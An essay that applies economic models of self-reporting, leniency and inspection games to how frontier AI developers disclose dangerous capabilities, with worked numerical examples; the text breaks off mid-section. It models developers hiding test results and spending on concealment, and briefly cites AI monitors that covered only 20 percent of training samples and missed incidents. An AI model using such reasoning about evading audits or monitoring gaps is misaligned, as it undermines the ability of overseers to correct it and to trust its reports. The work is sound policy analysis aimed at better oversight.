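# Economic models of self-reporting and inspection applied to the disclosure of AI capabilities

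## What does a developer gain and lose by reporting a capability honestly?

Self-reporting means telling an authority something unfavorable about oneself that it might never have learned otherwise. Economists have studied it mainly among polluters and cartels. They ask how often an authority must inspect, and how severely it must punish lies, to make honesty the better choice. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar choice. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding someone through making a biological weapon, then tell governments and the public what they found.

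Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model when an internal test suggests the model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended networks with little human help. The developer's published safety policy requires extra safeguards for that ability. If the developer reports the result, it has to build the safeguards and delay the launch, and it loses customers in the meantime. If it hides the result, by leaving the test out of its report or calling it inconclusive, it launches on time. It loses nothing by hiding the result if nobody ever finds out, but if an auditor or an uneasy employee reveals it, the developer must build the safeguards anyway and also pay a penalty. Such results are seldom clear, so a developer that wants to launch can usually find some reason to doubt them.

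### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, delay a release or notify someone. Most thresholds are part of if-then commitments, which are promises that a developer makes before the ability exists. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until it does. In its main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that would let them run it themselves.

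Directly testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon is impractical, since it would involve making and releasing real weapons. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that fails the easy questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a model that passes them may still be far from the threshold. Some commitments therefore include a buffer and call for safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, found that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. They applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails*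 (2026), published in Claims Journal, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI determined that one of its upcoming models was capable enough to need additional safety measures before launch. Developers do sometimes report honestly, then, but published cases cannot show how many others had similar results and kept quiet.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm to be expected, so the same model can be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had deferred setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category from the February 2026 version of its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation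 of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous edition. There may be good reasons for such revisions, since the tests and the science are new. Still, each developer sets its own thresholds and can change them, so it can avoid an unwelcome report without lying.

The promises also differ in what they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon promises several times not to deploy a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but does not commit to pausing development. Crossing a threshold would therefore interrupt less of Amazon's work than that of a company that also promised to pause training.

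### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

A developer sees its test results first, and outsiders often never see them in full. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders usually lack the developer's knowledge of the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the model's performance on internal evaluations. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed insiders, that unreleased systems at leading companies are far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders cannot simply build a copy and test it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anterola and colleagues point out that when a company relies on proprietary tests, even an outsider who knows exactly where the threshold lies has trouble verifying whether a model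 has crossed it. Criminologists call offences that never enter the record the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI, where the public record consists largely of what developers choose to publish.

However, a developer cannot be certain what its model can do. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a given dangerous ability, since a model that looks weak in testing may do better with different prompts or more tools. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in the filing for its stock-market listing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities that need restricting.

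A regulator that discovers an unreported capability still has to work out whether the developer knew about it, which complicates any penalty. The regulator could fine every developer that failed to report a capability, but it would then also fine honest companies whose tests were poor. Fining only developers proven to have lied would give liars a strong reason to claim that their tests missed the capability.

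### The reporting burden

The reporting burden, K, is what an honest report of a crossed threshold costs the developer, mainly through safeguards, delay and lost sales. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow model releases and that it has held back models, including GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Anthropic paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, and it warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

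These cases show that delay has a real cost, but they are imperfect evidence about K. They concern caution in general rather than a report that a threshold had been crossed, neither company put a dollar figure on the delay in these accounts, and firms have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a filing.

Disclosure has drawbacks even for a developer whose safeguards are ready. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that competitors may obtain trade secrets, the developer's reputation may suffer, its legal exposure may grow, and rivals that stay silent may avoid all of these harms. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a US clearing house for reports of dangerous abilities, calls the resulting lack of reporting to government a "reporting gap".

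K includes only the costs that a developer would avoid by hiding the capability. A developer that would install the safeguards anyway, because it fears an accident or a lawsuit, saves only the costs of disclosure by keeping quiet, so its K is small. For a developer that would launch without safeguards if it hid the capability, K also includes the full cost of the safeguards and the delay.

A developer that reports honestly gains mainly by avoiding the risk of punishment. Kolt and colleagues would add a reward by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. The public gains more, since an early report gives government and industry time to prepare before the capability spreads. But the people who benefit do not pay the developer for the warning, so their gain does little to offset K.

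A report of this kind also differs from the confessions in most economic models of self-reporting. A factory that reports an illegal discharge admits an offence, and the authority can reward it by cutting the fine. Under an if-then commitment, crossing a capability threshold starts the developer's duties but is not itself an offence, though the law can punish a developer for hiding the crossing or failing to test for it. The strictest commitments are close to an exception, because in the Carnegie example a developer that cannot protect such a model should not even store it. Ordinarily, though, a regulator has no fine to cut when a developer reports promptly, and it cannot sensibly waive the safeguards, because they are the reason it wanted the report.

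Leniency, a reduced sanction for a developer that comes forward before anyone catches it, therefore has a narrower use here. It can help a developer that concealed a result and now wants to correct the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours of this type, with reduced penalties or immunity for firms that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Cartel law has a stronger version, in which the first conspirator to confess receives immunity while the others face severe sanctions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the result a "race to confess". A developer that hides its own test result has no fellow conspirator to race against, but it has employees who know about the result and could reveal it. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models, according to IBTimes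 UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Notation and a running example

Five quantities describe the choice between reporting and hiding a capability. The example gives each an illustrative value, with money in millions of dollars. None is measured from a real developer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Reporting burden: what an honest report of a crossed threshold costs in safeguards, delay and lost sales | 100 |
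| p | Audit probability: the chance that someone checks a given report | 0.5 |
| q | Detection power: the chance that an audit finds a capability that the developer hid | 0.4 |
| S | Total loss if caught: everything the developer loses when its concealment comes to light | 500 |
| F | Penalty for concealment: the part of S that punishes hiding, equal to S − K | 400 |

S includes K because a developer that gets caught still has to build the safeguards. In the example, it pays 100 for the safeguards and a further 400 for having hidden the result. Its chance of getting caught is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so hiding costs it 100 on average, the same as an honest report. The example is therefore exactly at the limit of the truthful-reporting condition, which requires K to be at most p × q × S, and a small change in any of the numbers would make one choice less expensive than the other.

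Detection power depends heavily on what auditors may see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the minimal level, a company might describe its training data only in general terms, which protects its secrets but makes the evaluation less accurate. Even full access does not guarantee detection, since companies miss things in their own systems. *Deviant Machines* reports that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four, and that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two disclosed cases. Those figures concern misbehaviour by AI agents, so they do not give a value for q, but they make a value close to 1 hard to believe.

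An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Honest reporting combined with regular audits is an equilibrium only if the developer would not do better by hiding the capability and the inspector would not do better by skipping the audits. The inspector's condition is hard to meet, because audits of honest reports cost money and find nothing. Commitment is an inspector's ability to bind itself to an audit plan that it would later prefer to drop, for example through a law that fixes how many audits it must carry out.

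### False reports, late reports and missing tests

A false report places a model below a threshold when the developer's own evidence puts it above. Kolt and colleagues note that misreporting can be deliberate or inadvertent, and vague definitions make the two hard to tell apart. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found the current definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. The paper warns that vagueness can lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for silence, or too little, if they fear that some reports will fall outside legal protection.

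A late report is true but arrives after others could best have used it. The developer keeps the revenue from the weeks in between while the public bears the risk. A developer can be late without acting in bad faith. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Deadlines are also harder to set for capabilities than for accidents. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which happens on a particular day, but a capability may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

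In the third case the developer runs no test, or only a weak one, and has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, which economists treat as deliberate ignorance. An auditor who reads the company's files will find no hidden result, because none exists, and would have to test the model directly. A value of q estimated for false reports, where the evidence is inside the company, therefore does not apply to missing tests.

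Three bodies of economic theory bear on these failures, but economists proved their main results for settings other than AI. Models of AI auditing and regulation exist, but none seems to apply the theory of self-reporting directly to capability reports, so each result needs an argument before it carries over. The theory of self-reporting in law enforcement takes the chance of detection, p, as given and derives the penalties and leniency that would make violators better off coming forward. Inspection games treat the inspector as a player with its own costs and incentives, so p is determined within the model. Models of costly verification assume that the inspector cannot check every claim and derive which reports to check, including whether a developer that claims to have found nothing should expect more scrutiny than one that admits to a crossing.

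## When does reporting cost less than hiding?

The theory of self-reporting extends a simpler theory in which offenders keep quiet. Becker (1968) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money another way. In his model, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than their basic motives, and an authority can raise the costs by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly.

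### Becker's expected sanction

Suppose an offender gains Y from an offence. The authorities convict him with probability p, and he then loses f, the monetary equivalent of the punishment. His expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much he values each outcome. If he is risk-neutral, he cares only about the average outcome, so he minds a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 as much as a certain loss of $100. The offence is then worth Y − pf to him, and economists call pf the expected sanction.

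An authority can change the probability of detection p and the fine f together while keeping the expected fine, pf, the same. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, start with a fine of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of detection, then raise the fine to $10,000 and lower the chance to 10 percent. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, so risk-neutral offenders behave as before, while the authority spends much less on detection. Becker concluded that an authority facing such offenders would do best to bring the probability close to zero and raise the punishment to compensate. But he noted that, in practice, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high.

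### Kaplow and Shavell's model

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives offenders the option to confess, which they lack in Becker's model. In the paper's simplest model, each person decides whether to commit one harmful act, whose benefit b varies from person to person. The authority examines people at random with probability p, each examination costs c, and anyone found guilty pays s. Without self-reporting, a person commits the act if b is at least ps. The authority cannot tell the guilty from the innocent in advance, so it spends an average of pc per person across the whole population.

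Suppose the authority now lets people admit the act in exchange for a smaller sanction, r, and no examination. Anyone who says nothing faces the same chance of examination and the same s as before. A guilty person therefore reports if r is at most ps. (Kaplow and Shavell assume that people tell the truth when the two are equal.) If the authority sets r equal to ps, the expected sanction is the same as under the old scheme, so the same people commit the act. But the authority no longer has to examine those who admit it, which saves pc for each of them.

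In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a fine of $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of detection make the expected fine $100. Offering a $99 fine to violators who report themselves would lead them to come forward with almost no loss of deterrence. If 1,000 firms faced these terms and 300 broke the rule, an authority without self-reporting would examine about 100 firms and catch about 30 violators. With self-reporting, all 300 violators would come forward, and the authority would examine about 70 of the remaining 700 firms.

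In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best r equals ps. If r were above ps, nobody would report. If r were below ps, say $80 in the example, the authority could cut its examinations from 10 to 8 percent, at which point r would equal ps. Violators would still report and pay $80, so their behaviour would not change and the authority would spend less. The sanction for the unreported, s, should be as high as possible because, as Becker argued, a higher s allows a lower p. Self-reporting strengthens this argument because all the guilty come forward, so nobody actually suffers the severe sanction.

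When examinations are expensive, the best policy without self-reporting may be to examine nobody, but with self-reporting some enforcement is always better than none. At a very low p, almost everyone commits the act, but almost everyone also admits it, so few people remain to examine. This assumes that the authority keeps its promise to examine people who stay silent, even after every guilty person has confessed. Inspection games cast doubt on that assumption.

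### From violations to capabilities

Part of this argument applies easily to AI developers. A developer that finds its model has crossed a threshold faces the same kind of choice as Kaplow and Shavell's violators. If it reports, it is certain to bear the reporting burden, K, and if it hides the finding, it risks a larger total loss, S, if caught.

The chance of losing S has two parts because audits miss things. Kaplow and Shavell allow for this in an extension, where an examination wrongly clears a guilty person with some probability. The expected sanction for silence is then p times s times the probability that the examination gets it right. That last probability is what detection power, q, measures. A developer therefore reports if

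K ≤ p × q × S.

This is the truthful-reporting condition. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority starts from p and s and chooses r to fit them, but an AI regulator has to take K roughly as given and choose audits and penalties large enough to match it.

The condition also shows how large the penalty for concealment, F, must be. Replacing S with K + F and solving gives

F ≥ K × (1 − pq) / (pq).

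In the running example, pq is 0.2, so F must be at least 100 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 400, which makes S 500. The required penalty falls quickly as the chance of getting caught rises.

| Chance of getting caught (pq) | Smallest total loss (S) | Smallest penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 25 |

All figures are in millions of dollars and assume a K of 100. With q at 0.4, pq cannot exceed 0.4, so the regulator cannot get beyond the fourth row even if it checks every report. It can do so only by improving the audits, for example by giving auditors better access to the model.

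The penalty F can include losses from customers who leave, investors who sue and partners who cancel contracts because the developer lied, as well as any fine. S is net of any gains the developer keeps, so if it launched early and earned 30 that it can keep, its other losses have to be 30 higher for S to remain at 500. Employees can also reveal a capability that no auditor looked for. If a leak has a 10 percent chance of exposing the developer independently of the audit, the developer's total chance of getting caught rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and the smallest adequate S falls from 500 to about 357.

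A developer decides whether to report based on its own estimate of these quantities. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the sanctions they perceive, which may differ from the real ones for a long time after a change in policy. Suppose a regulator raises p from 0.5 to 0.65. Hiding now costs 130 on average, more than the 100 that reporting costs. A developer that believes p is only 0.4 will estimate the cost of hiding at 80 and hide the result anyway.

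Kaplow and Shavell's conclusions about social welfare are harder to transfer. Their r is a payment from the offender to the state, so society loses nothing when someone pays it, whereas K uses up real resources and provides protection in return. Their model is also about discouraging a harmful act, but a regulator may not want to discourage developers from training a model that later turns out to cross a threshold. Heavier penalties for hiding need not discourage training, because once the condition holds, a developer that crosses a threshold reports it and pays K, however large S becomes.

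High penalties can hurt innocent developers when audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a hidden capability in a model that is below the threshold. With an audit probability of p = 0.5 and a penalty of S = 500, an honest developer with nothing to report faces an expected loss of 12.5. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when the scheme works, everyone it punishes for a false report is innocent, because the guilty have already confessed. Capability tests are noisy enough for this to matter, so a regulator has a reason not to raise S far above the level that the condition requires, even though the maximum penalty is optimal in their basic model.

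The advice to set r exactly equal to ps is also risky here because it assumes that the authority knows every number and that indifferent people tell the truth. A regulator that underestimates K even slightly will get no honest reports from a developer in that position, so it needs some margin.

### Leniency for late reports

Leniency reduces F for a developer that hid a result and later reports it. Let D be the sanction that a late reporter still pays on top of K, and let V be what the developer gained from the delay, such as extra sales.

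The developer makes two decisions at different times. When it first sees the result, it can report at once, which costs K, or report later, which costs K + D − V. Reporting at once is at least as good if D is at least V. Suppose the developer delays anyway. It now has V in hand whatever it does next, so V drops out of the comparison. Coming forward costs K + D from this point, while staying silent costs pqS on average. It will come forward if D is at most pqS − K. Leniency therefore works only if

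V ≤ D ≤ pqS − K.

At p = 0.5, pqS and K are both 100, so the upper limit on D is zero, and any positive sanction for late reporting would make staying silent cheaper than coming forward. At p = 0.65, hiding costs 130 on average and the upper limit is 30. If delay brought the developer 15, D could be anywhere between 15 and 30. With D at 20, reporting at once costs 100, and reporting late costs 105 after subtracting the gain from delay. A developer that has already waited would pay 120 to come forward, compared with an average of 130 for staying silent.

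Full amnesty, with D at zero, would lead any developer that had already waited to report. But it would also make waiting the better plan from the start, since a developer could collect its 15, report afterwards and end up paying only 85. Developers that expect the amnesty will therefore wait, even if they would otherwise have reported at once.

An amnesty that stays open until an audit begins is worse still. At p = 0.65, a developer could hide the result and confess only if an audit came. It would pay K with probability 0.65 and nothing otherwise, or 65 on average, even before counting any gain from delay. The prospect of an audit would then no longer deter hiding. To prevent this, the regulator needs a higher sanction for confessions made after an audit notice. In the example, D must be at least 54 at that stage for waiting to cost as much as prompt reporting. It can be as high as 100, because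 a developer that is certain of an audit would lose 0.4 × 500 = 200 on average by staying silent.

Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that criminals who confess should get a large reduction in their sanction when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police already have a lot, because the suspect is then more likely to be punished anyway. An employee's complaint or a request for documents would likewise raise a developer's chance of punishment.

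The gain from delay, V, also grows with time. If it grows by 0.5 a day, V is 15 after 30 days and 30 after 60 days, which is the most that a late reporter would pay in the example. Beyond 60 days, no value of D can both remove the profit from delay and persuade the developer to confess. A regulator would have to either accept a confession on terms that reward the delay or go without one.

The business school ESMT Berlin describes a model that rewards early disclosure. Only the firm knows when a violation happens. The regulator inspects periodically and offers a subsidy for disclosure that shrinks each day between inspections, at a rate tied to what the firm gains by waiting. The subsidy reaches zero at the next inspection and then returns to its highest level. In the running example, a reward of 20 for reporting at once could make an amnesty with D at zero workable even at p = 0.5. The developer's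 net burden would be 80 if it reported at once, 85 if it reported late (after the gain of 15), and 100 if it hid for good. One objection is that the reward pays developers for crossing a dangerous threshold. With a burden of 100, a reward of 20 would not make crossing profitable in itself, but it would reduce the net burden.

In the pure model nobody reports late, because a developer that would ever want to confess does so at once. Leniency is useful because real developers change their minds. A new chief executive may not want to inherit the secret, a second round of tests may confirm a doubtful result, or the company may realise that audits are more likely than it thought. The confessions that follow may not be important ones, however. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found signs that the violations disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's leniency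 policy were mostly minor.

### When self-reporting saves audits

Arun Malik worked on the same problem independently, in a 1993 article about regulating pollution that partly depends on chance. In his model, the regulator can audit less often when firms report their own violations, but it must impose penalties more often because it learns about every violation. If penalties are expensive to impose, self-reporting may cost more than it saves.

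Kaplow and Shavell include an administrative cost d for processing one report and collecting the payment. If the authority examines people with probability p, at a cost of c per examination, self-reporting saves pc for each guilty person but adds (1 − p)d for handling people who would never have been examined. Adapting this to audits that detect a crossing only with probability q gives a net saving per crossing of pc − (1 − pq)d. Suppose p = 0.5, q = 0.4, and an audit costs 2. If handling a report costs 1, self-reporting saves 1 on audits and adds 0.8 in handling, a net saving of 0.2. If handling a report costs 2, the regulator spends 0.6 more than it would without self-reporting.

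That could easily happen with AI. Handling a capability report means checking whether the new safeguards work, which may take as much skill as finding the capability. Kaplow and Shavell's savings also depend on how the authority enforces the law. It saves money when it examines people one by one, but the savings may vanish when it posts officers to watch everybody, like police at a roadside, because the officers have to stay even if a few drivers confess. An auditor who works permanently inside an AI company is more like the roadside police than the occasional examiner, and costs the same whether or not the developer reports.

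Saving audit money matters when an authority oversees thousands of polluters. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the savings would be modest at best. The main argument for honest capability reports therefore has to be what people can do with the information.

### Repair after a report, and spending to avoid detection

Kaplow and Shavell note only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may make it easier to limit the damage. Innes (1999) built a model around this benefit in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*. In his model, firms that hide a violation clean up only if they are caught, while firms that report always clean up to the efficient level. The government can also raise penalties for non-reporters at no cost and use the extra deterrence to reduce its enforcement effort.

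The developer's condition for reporting, K ≤ pqS, stays the same, but the regulator gains more from meeting it. In the running example, a hidden capability is discovered only 20 percent of the time, so 80 percent of hidden models never get the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent expected harm worth 1,000, hiding means that 800 of it is not prevented. That is far more than any saving on audits, and it can justify a higher p than Kaplow and Shavell's calculation would.

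The harm from some AI capabilities is harder to undo than a spill. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and reporting the capability only warns people. The harm from a late report may then be many times V, the developer's gain from delay. A sanction based on V is enough to make prompt reporting the better choice for the developer, but it doesn't reflect the size of the harm.

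Developers can also spend money on not getting caught. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) adds this spending to the model and identifies another advantage of self-reporting, which is that people who confess have no reason to spend money on hiding what they did. A developer might keep a worrying test result within a small team, avoid written records, or design a follow-up test that is likely to find less.

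The condition changes when the developer can spend money on concealment. Let A be that spending, and let detection power q fall as A rises. Hiding now costs A plus p × q × S at the reduced q, and the developer will choose the A that minimizes this total. Honest reporting is the better choice only if K is no greater than that minimum. At p = 0.65 and S = 500, hiding without precautions costs 130. If spending 20 cuts q from 0.4 to 0.2, hiding costs 20 + 65 = 85, and a developer with a K of 100 will hide. S would have to rise to about 615 to make honest reporting the better choice again.

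Raising S is an awkward remedy because a developer with more to lose gains more from hiding the evidence well. In the example, concealment reduces the expected loss by 65 when S is 500 and by 80 when S is 615, while the cost of concealment stays at 20. Rules that make concealment difficult, such as a duty to keep all test records, do not have this side effect. *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties* makes a related criticism of the usual theory, arguing that setting the expected penalty equal to the violator's gain is no longer the best policy once violators' spending on avoidance counts as a cost.

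Evasion also affects when audits should take place. *Audit Evasion* models a firm that alone can see when a problem has occurred and can put effort into making audits less effective. In this model, random audit dates are best unless evasion works poorly and the firm cannot afford to correct the problem itself, in which case fixed dates are better. Large AI developers can probably afford most corrections, which favours random dates. Random dates also make it harder for a firm to delay confessing until just before an expected inspection.

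Some developers will be better at hiding than others. *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (Innes 2000) finds that when violators differ in their chances of getting caught, the best policy leads only those with a high enough chance to report. Suppose inspections have detection powers of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 against three developers, all facing p = 0.65 and S = 500. Hiding costs them 195, 130 and 65 on average, so the first two report and the third does not. S would have to reach about 769 for the third to report.

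Letting the best-hidden violators go may be sensible for ordinary pollution, but it is much harder to accept for dangerous capabilities. One unreported model could matter more than all the reported ones, and the developer most able to hide may also have the weakest outside scrutiny of its safety. A regulator that cannot raise S that far would have to audit such a developer more often or give its auditors more access.

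### Risk and limited ability to pay

The analysis so far assumes that the developer cares only about its average loss. In the working-paper version of their article, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) consider risk-averse people, who would pay extra to avoid a gamble. Such people accept a sure sanction larger than ps because confessing removes the risk. The same would hold for a cautious developer. Suppose it is worth 1,000 and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of its wealth matters equally. A 20 percent chance of losing 500 is then as bad as a sure loss of about 129. The developer would report with a K of up to about 129, although the truthful-reporting condition sets the limit at 100.

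A developer that likes risk is harder to persuade to report. If the value it places on money rises with the square of its wealth, it treats the same gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of 78, so it would hide with a K of 100. Becker thought that criminals often behaved this way, because studies of felonies found that they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Auditing more often deters a risk-loving developer more than raising the penalty by the same proportion, while the reverse is true for a cautious one.

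It is unclear which type AI companies are. Economists often treat large firms as roughly risk-neutral because their owners can spread their investments. But managers may lose their jobs over a scandal, which would make them more careful than the owners. A company that will run out of money unless its next model launches on time may gamble, since it has little to lose.

The last case is about ability to pay. Kaplow and Shavell cap s at a person's wealth, and a company cannot lose more than it has either. If a developer can lose at most 300, the truthful-reporting condition with a K of 100 requires pq to be at least one third, so with q at 0.4 the regulator has to check at least 83 percent of reports. If the developer can lose at most 200, pq must reach 0.5, which is impossible with q at 0.4 even if the regulator audits every report. A legal ceiling on fines works the same way, except that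 losses of customers and reputation come on top of the fine.

A regulator in that position could improve its audits or help pay for the safeguards, which lowers K. It could also threaten the people who sign the report with personal penalties. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening to imprison those who hide a violation encourages self-reporting at little cost, because the guilty confess and nobody serves the sentence. Polinsky and Shavell add that personal penalties can help even when a firm could pay its own fine, because the worst a firm can do to an employee is stop paying him.

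Personal penalties work well only if auditors rarely accuse the innocent. A safety officer who could go to prison over an ambiguous test might report nearly everything, making it hard for the regulator to tell real threshold crossings from defensive reports. As Becker expected, courts may also be less willing to punish when penalties are higher. If doubling the penalty S from 500 to 1,000 halves the chance that they punish a developer exposed by an audit, the expected loss from hiding doesn't change.

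## How often must an inspector look, and will it keep looking?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority always keeps its promise to audit. In inspection games, the inspector instead chooses whether to look, the person under inspection chooses whether to break a rule, and each tries to anticipate the other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control work in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

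### The two-by-two game

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold can report the crossing or hide it. The inspector decides whether to audit without knowing which the developer chose. An audit costs 4 (money is again in millions of dollars), and each audit that finds a hidden capability prevents harm to the public worth 50. Detection power, q, is 0.4, so auditing a developer that hides the crossing prevents 20 of harm on average.

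| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | Developer loses 100; inspector loses 4 | Developer loses 100; inspector loses 0 |
| Developer hides | Developer loses 200; inspector loses 34 | Developer loses 0; inspector loses 50 |

The inspector's losses include the cost of the audit and any harm that nobody prevents. When the developer hides a capability and the inspector looks, the audit costs 4 and misses the capability 60 percent of the time, which adds 30 in expected harm.

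No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable. If the inspector always looks, the developer reports, but then the inspector can save 4 by not looking. Once the inspector stops looking, the developer hides, and the inspector wants to look again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes this cycle as the defining feature of inspection games. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing.

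To find those probabilities, let p be the chance that the inspector looks and h the chance that the developer hides. Hiding costs the developer 200p on average and reporting costs 100, so it has no preference between them when p is 0.5. An audit costs the inspector 4 and prevents 20h of harm on average, so the inspector has no preference when h is 0.2. In general, with c for the cost of an audit and H for the harm that a detection prevents,

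p = K / (qS) and h = c / (qH).

How often the inspector looks depends only on the developer's stakes. The developer hides as often as it can without giving the inspector a reason to look every time, so its rate of hiding depends only on the inspector's stakes, which are the cost of audits and the harm they prevent.

The variable h is better read as the share of crossings that developers hide over many models, some of them for reasons the inspector cannot see, because companies do not decide at random whether to lie to a regulator. The value of 0.2 is not a forecast. An inspector that valued the harm avoided by each detection at 1,000, the figure used earlier for the benefit of safeguards, would tolerate only 1 percent of hiding instead of 20, because it would look at the slightest suspicion. But the public bears that harm, and an agency's staff and budget may reflect only a small part of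 it.

The table also assumes that the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose only half of all models have, and the inspector cannot tell which. An audit then prevents only 10h of harm on average, and h rises to 0.4. If fewer than one model in five has crossed, an audit is not worth its cost even when every developer with something to hide hides it. The inspector never looks, and the developers know it. An inspector left to its own judgement is therefore least reliable when dangerous capabilities are rare. (It can do better by letting audits depend on what each report contains, which is a separate problem.)

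### Why a larger penalty may not reduce hiding

In Becker's theory, and in Kaplow and Shavell's, doubling the total loss if caught, S, to 1,000 should make hiding less attractive. In the inspection game, the inspector responds by looking half as often. The developer is indifferent between its options when p × 0.4 × 1,000 = 100, so p falls to 0.25. The developer still hides 20 percent of the time, because neither the cost of an audit nor the harm it prevents has changed.

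The inspector's average spending on audits falls from 2 to 1. But with fewer audits it misses more hidden capabilities, so the average harm rises from 8 to 9 and the inspector's total loss stays at 10.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, made this result well known by modelling crime as a game between criminals and the police. He argued that earlier work treated the offender's choice as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation and left out the police as players with their own aims. According to Spengler, of the University of York, Tsebelis's account implies that Becker's advice to combine high penalties with little detection holds only when the offender faces a decision problem rather than an opponent.

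The claim in Tsebelis's title is too strong as a general rule, because large changes in S can change the kind of equilibrium. If S is below 250, the expected loss from hiding is below 100 even when an audit is certain, so the developer always hides. Raising S from 200 to 500 would therefore cut hiding from 100 percent to 20 percent. Further increases would not reduce it.

The result also requires that the penalty not change the inspector's own payoffs. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo 2007) splits the payoffs in Tsebelis's game into their components, takes their values from empirical studies, and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending. If the agency in the running example keeps 5 percent of each penalty, raising S from 500 to 1,000 raises the value of a detection to the agency from 70 to 95, and hiding falls from about 14 percent to about 11. Larger penalties can also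 increase hiding. If they bring longer court fights that cost the agency an extra 10 per detection, hiding rises from 20 percent to 25.

An agency that plans its audits once a year would still audit at a rate of 0.5 just after S doubled. Hiding would then cost 200 on average, and any developer that understood this would report. The next year, the agency would see that its audits had found nothing and cut the budget, and developers would start hiding capabilities again. Higher penalties may therefore produce a period of honest reporting, whose length depends on how quickly the agency cuts its audits.

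### Announcing the rate in advance

Game theorists call the remedy inspector leadership. The inspector announces how often it will look and commits to that rate before the developer chooses. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) credits the idea to Michael Maschler, who in 1966 imagined an inspector committing to a "roulette wheel" that determines when to inspect.

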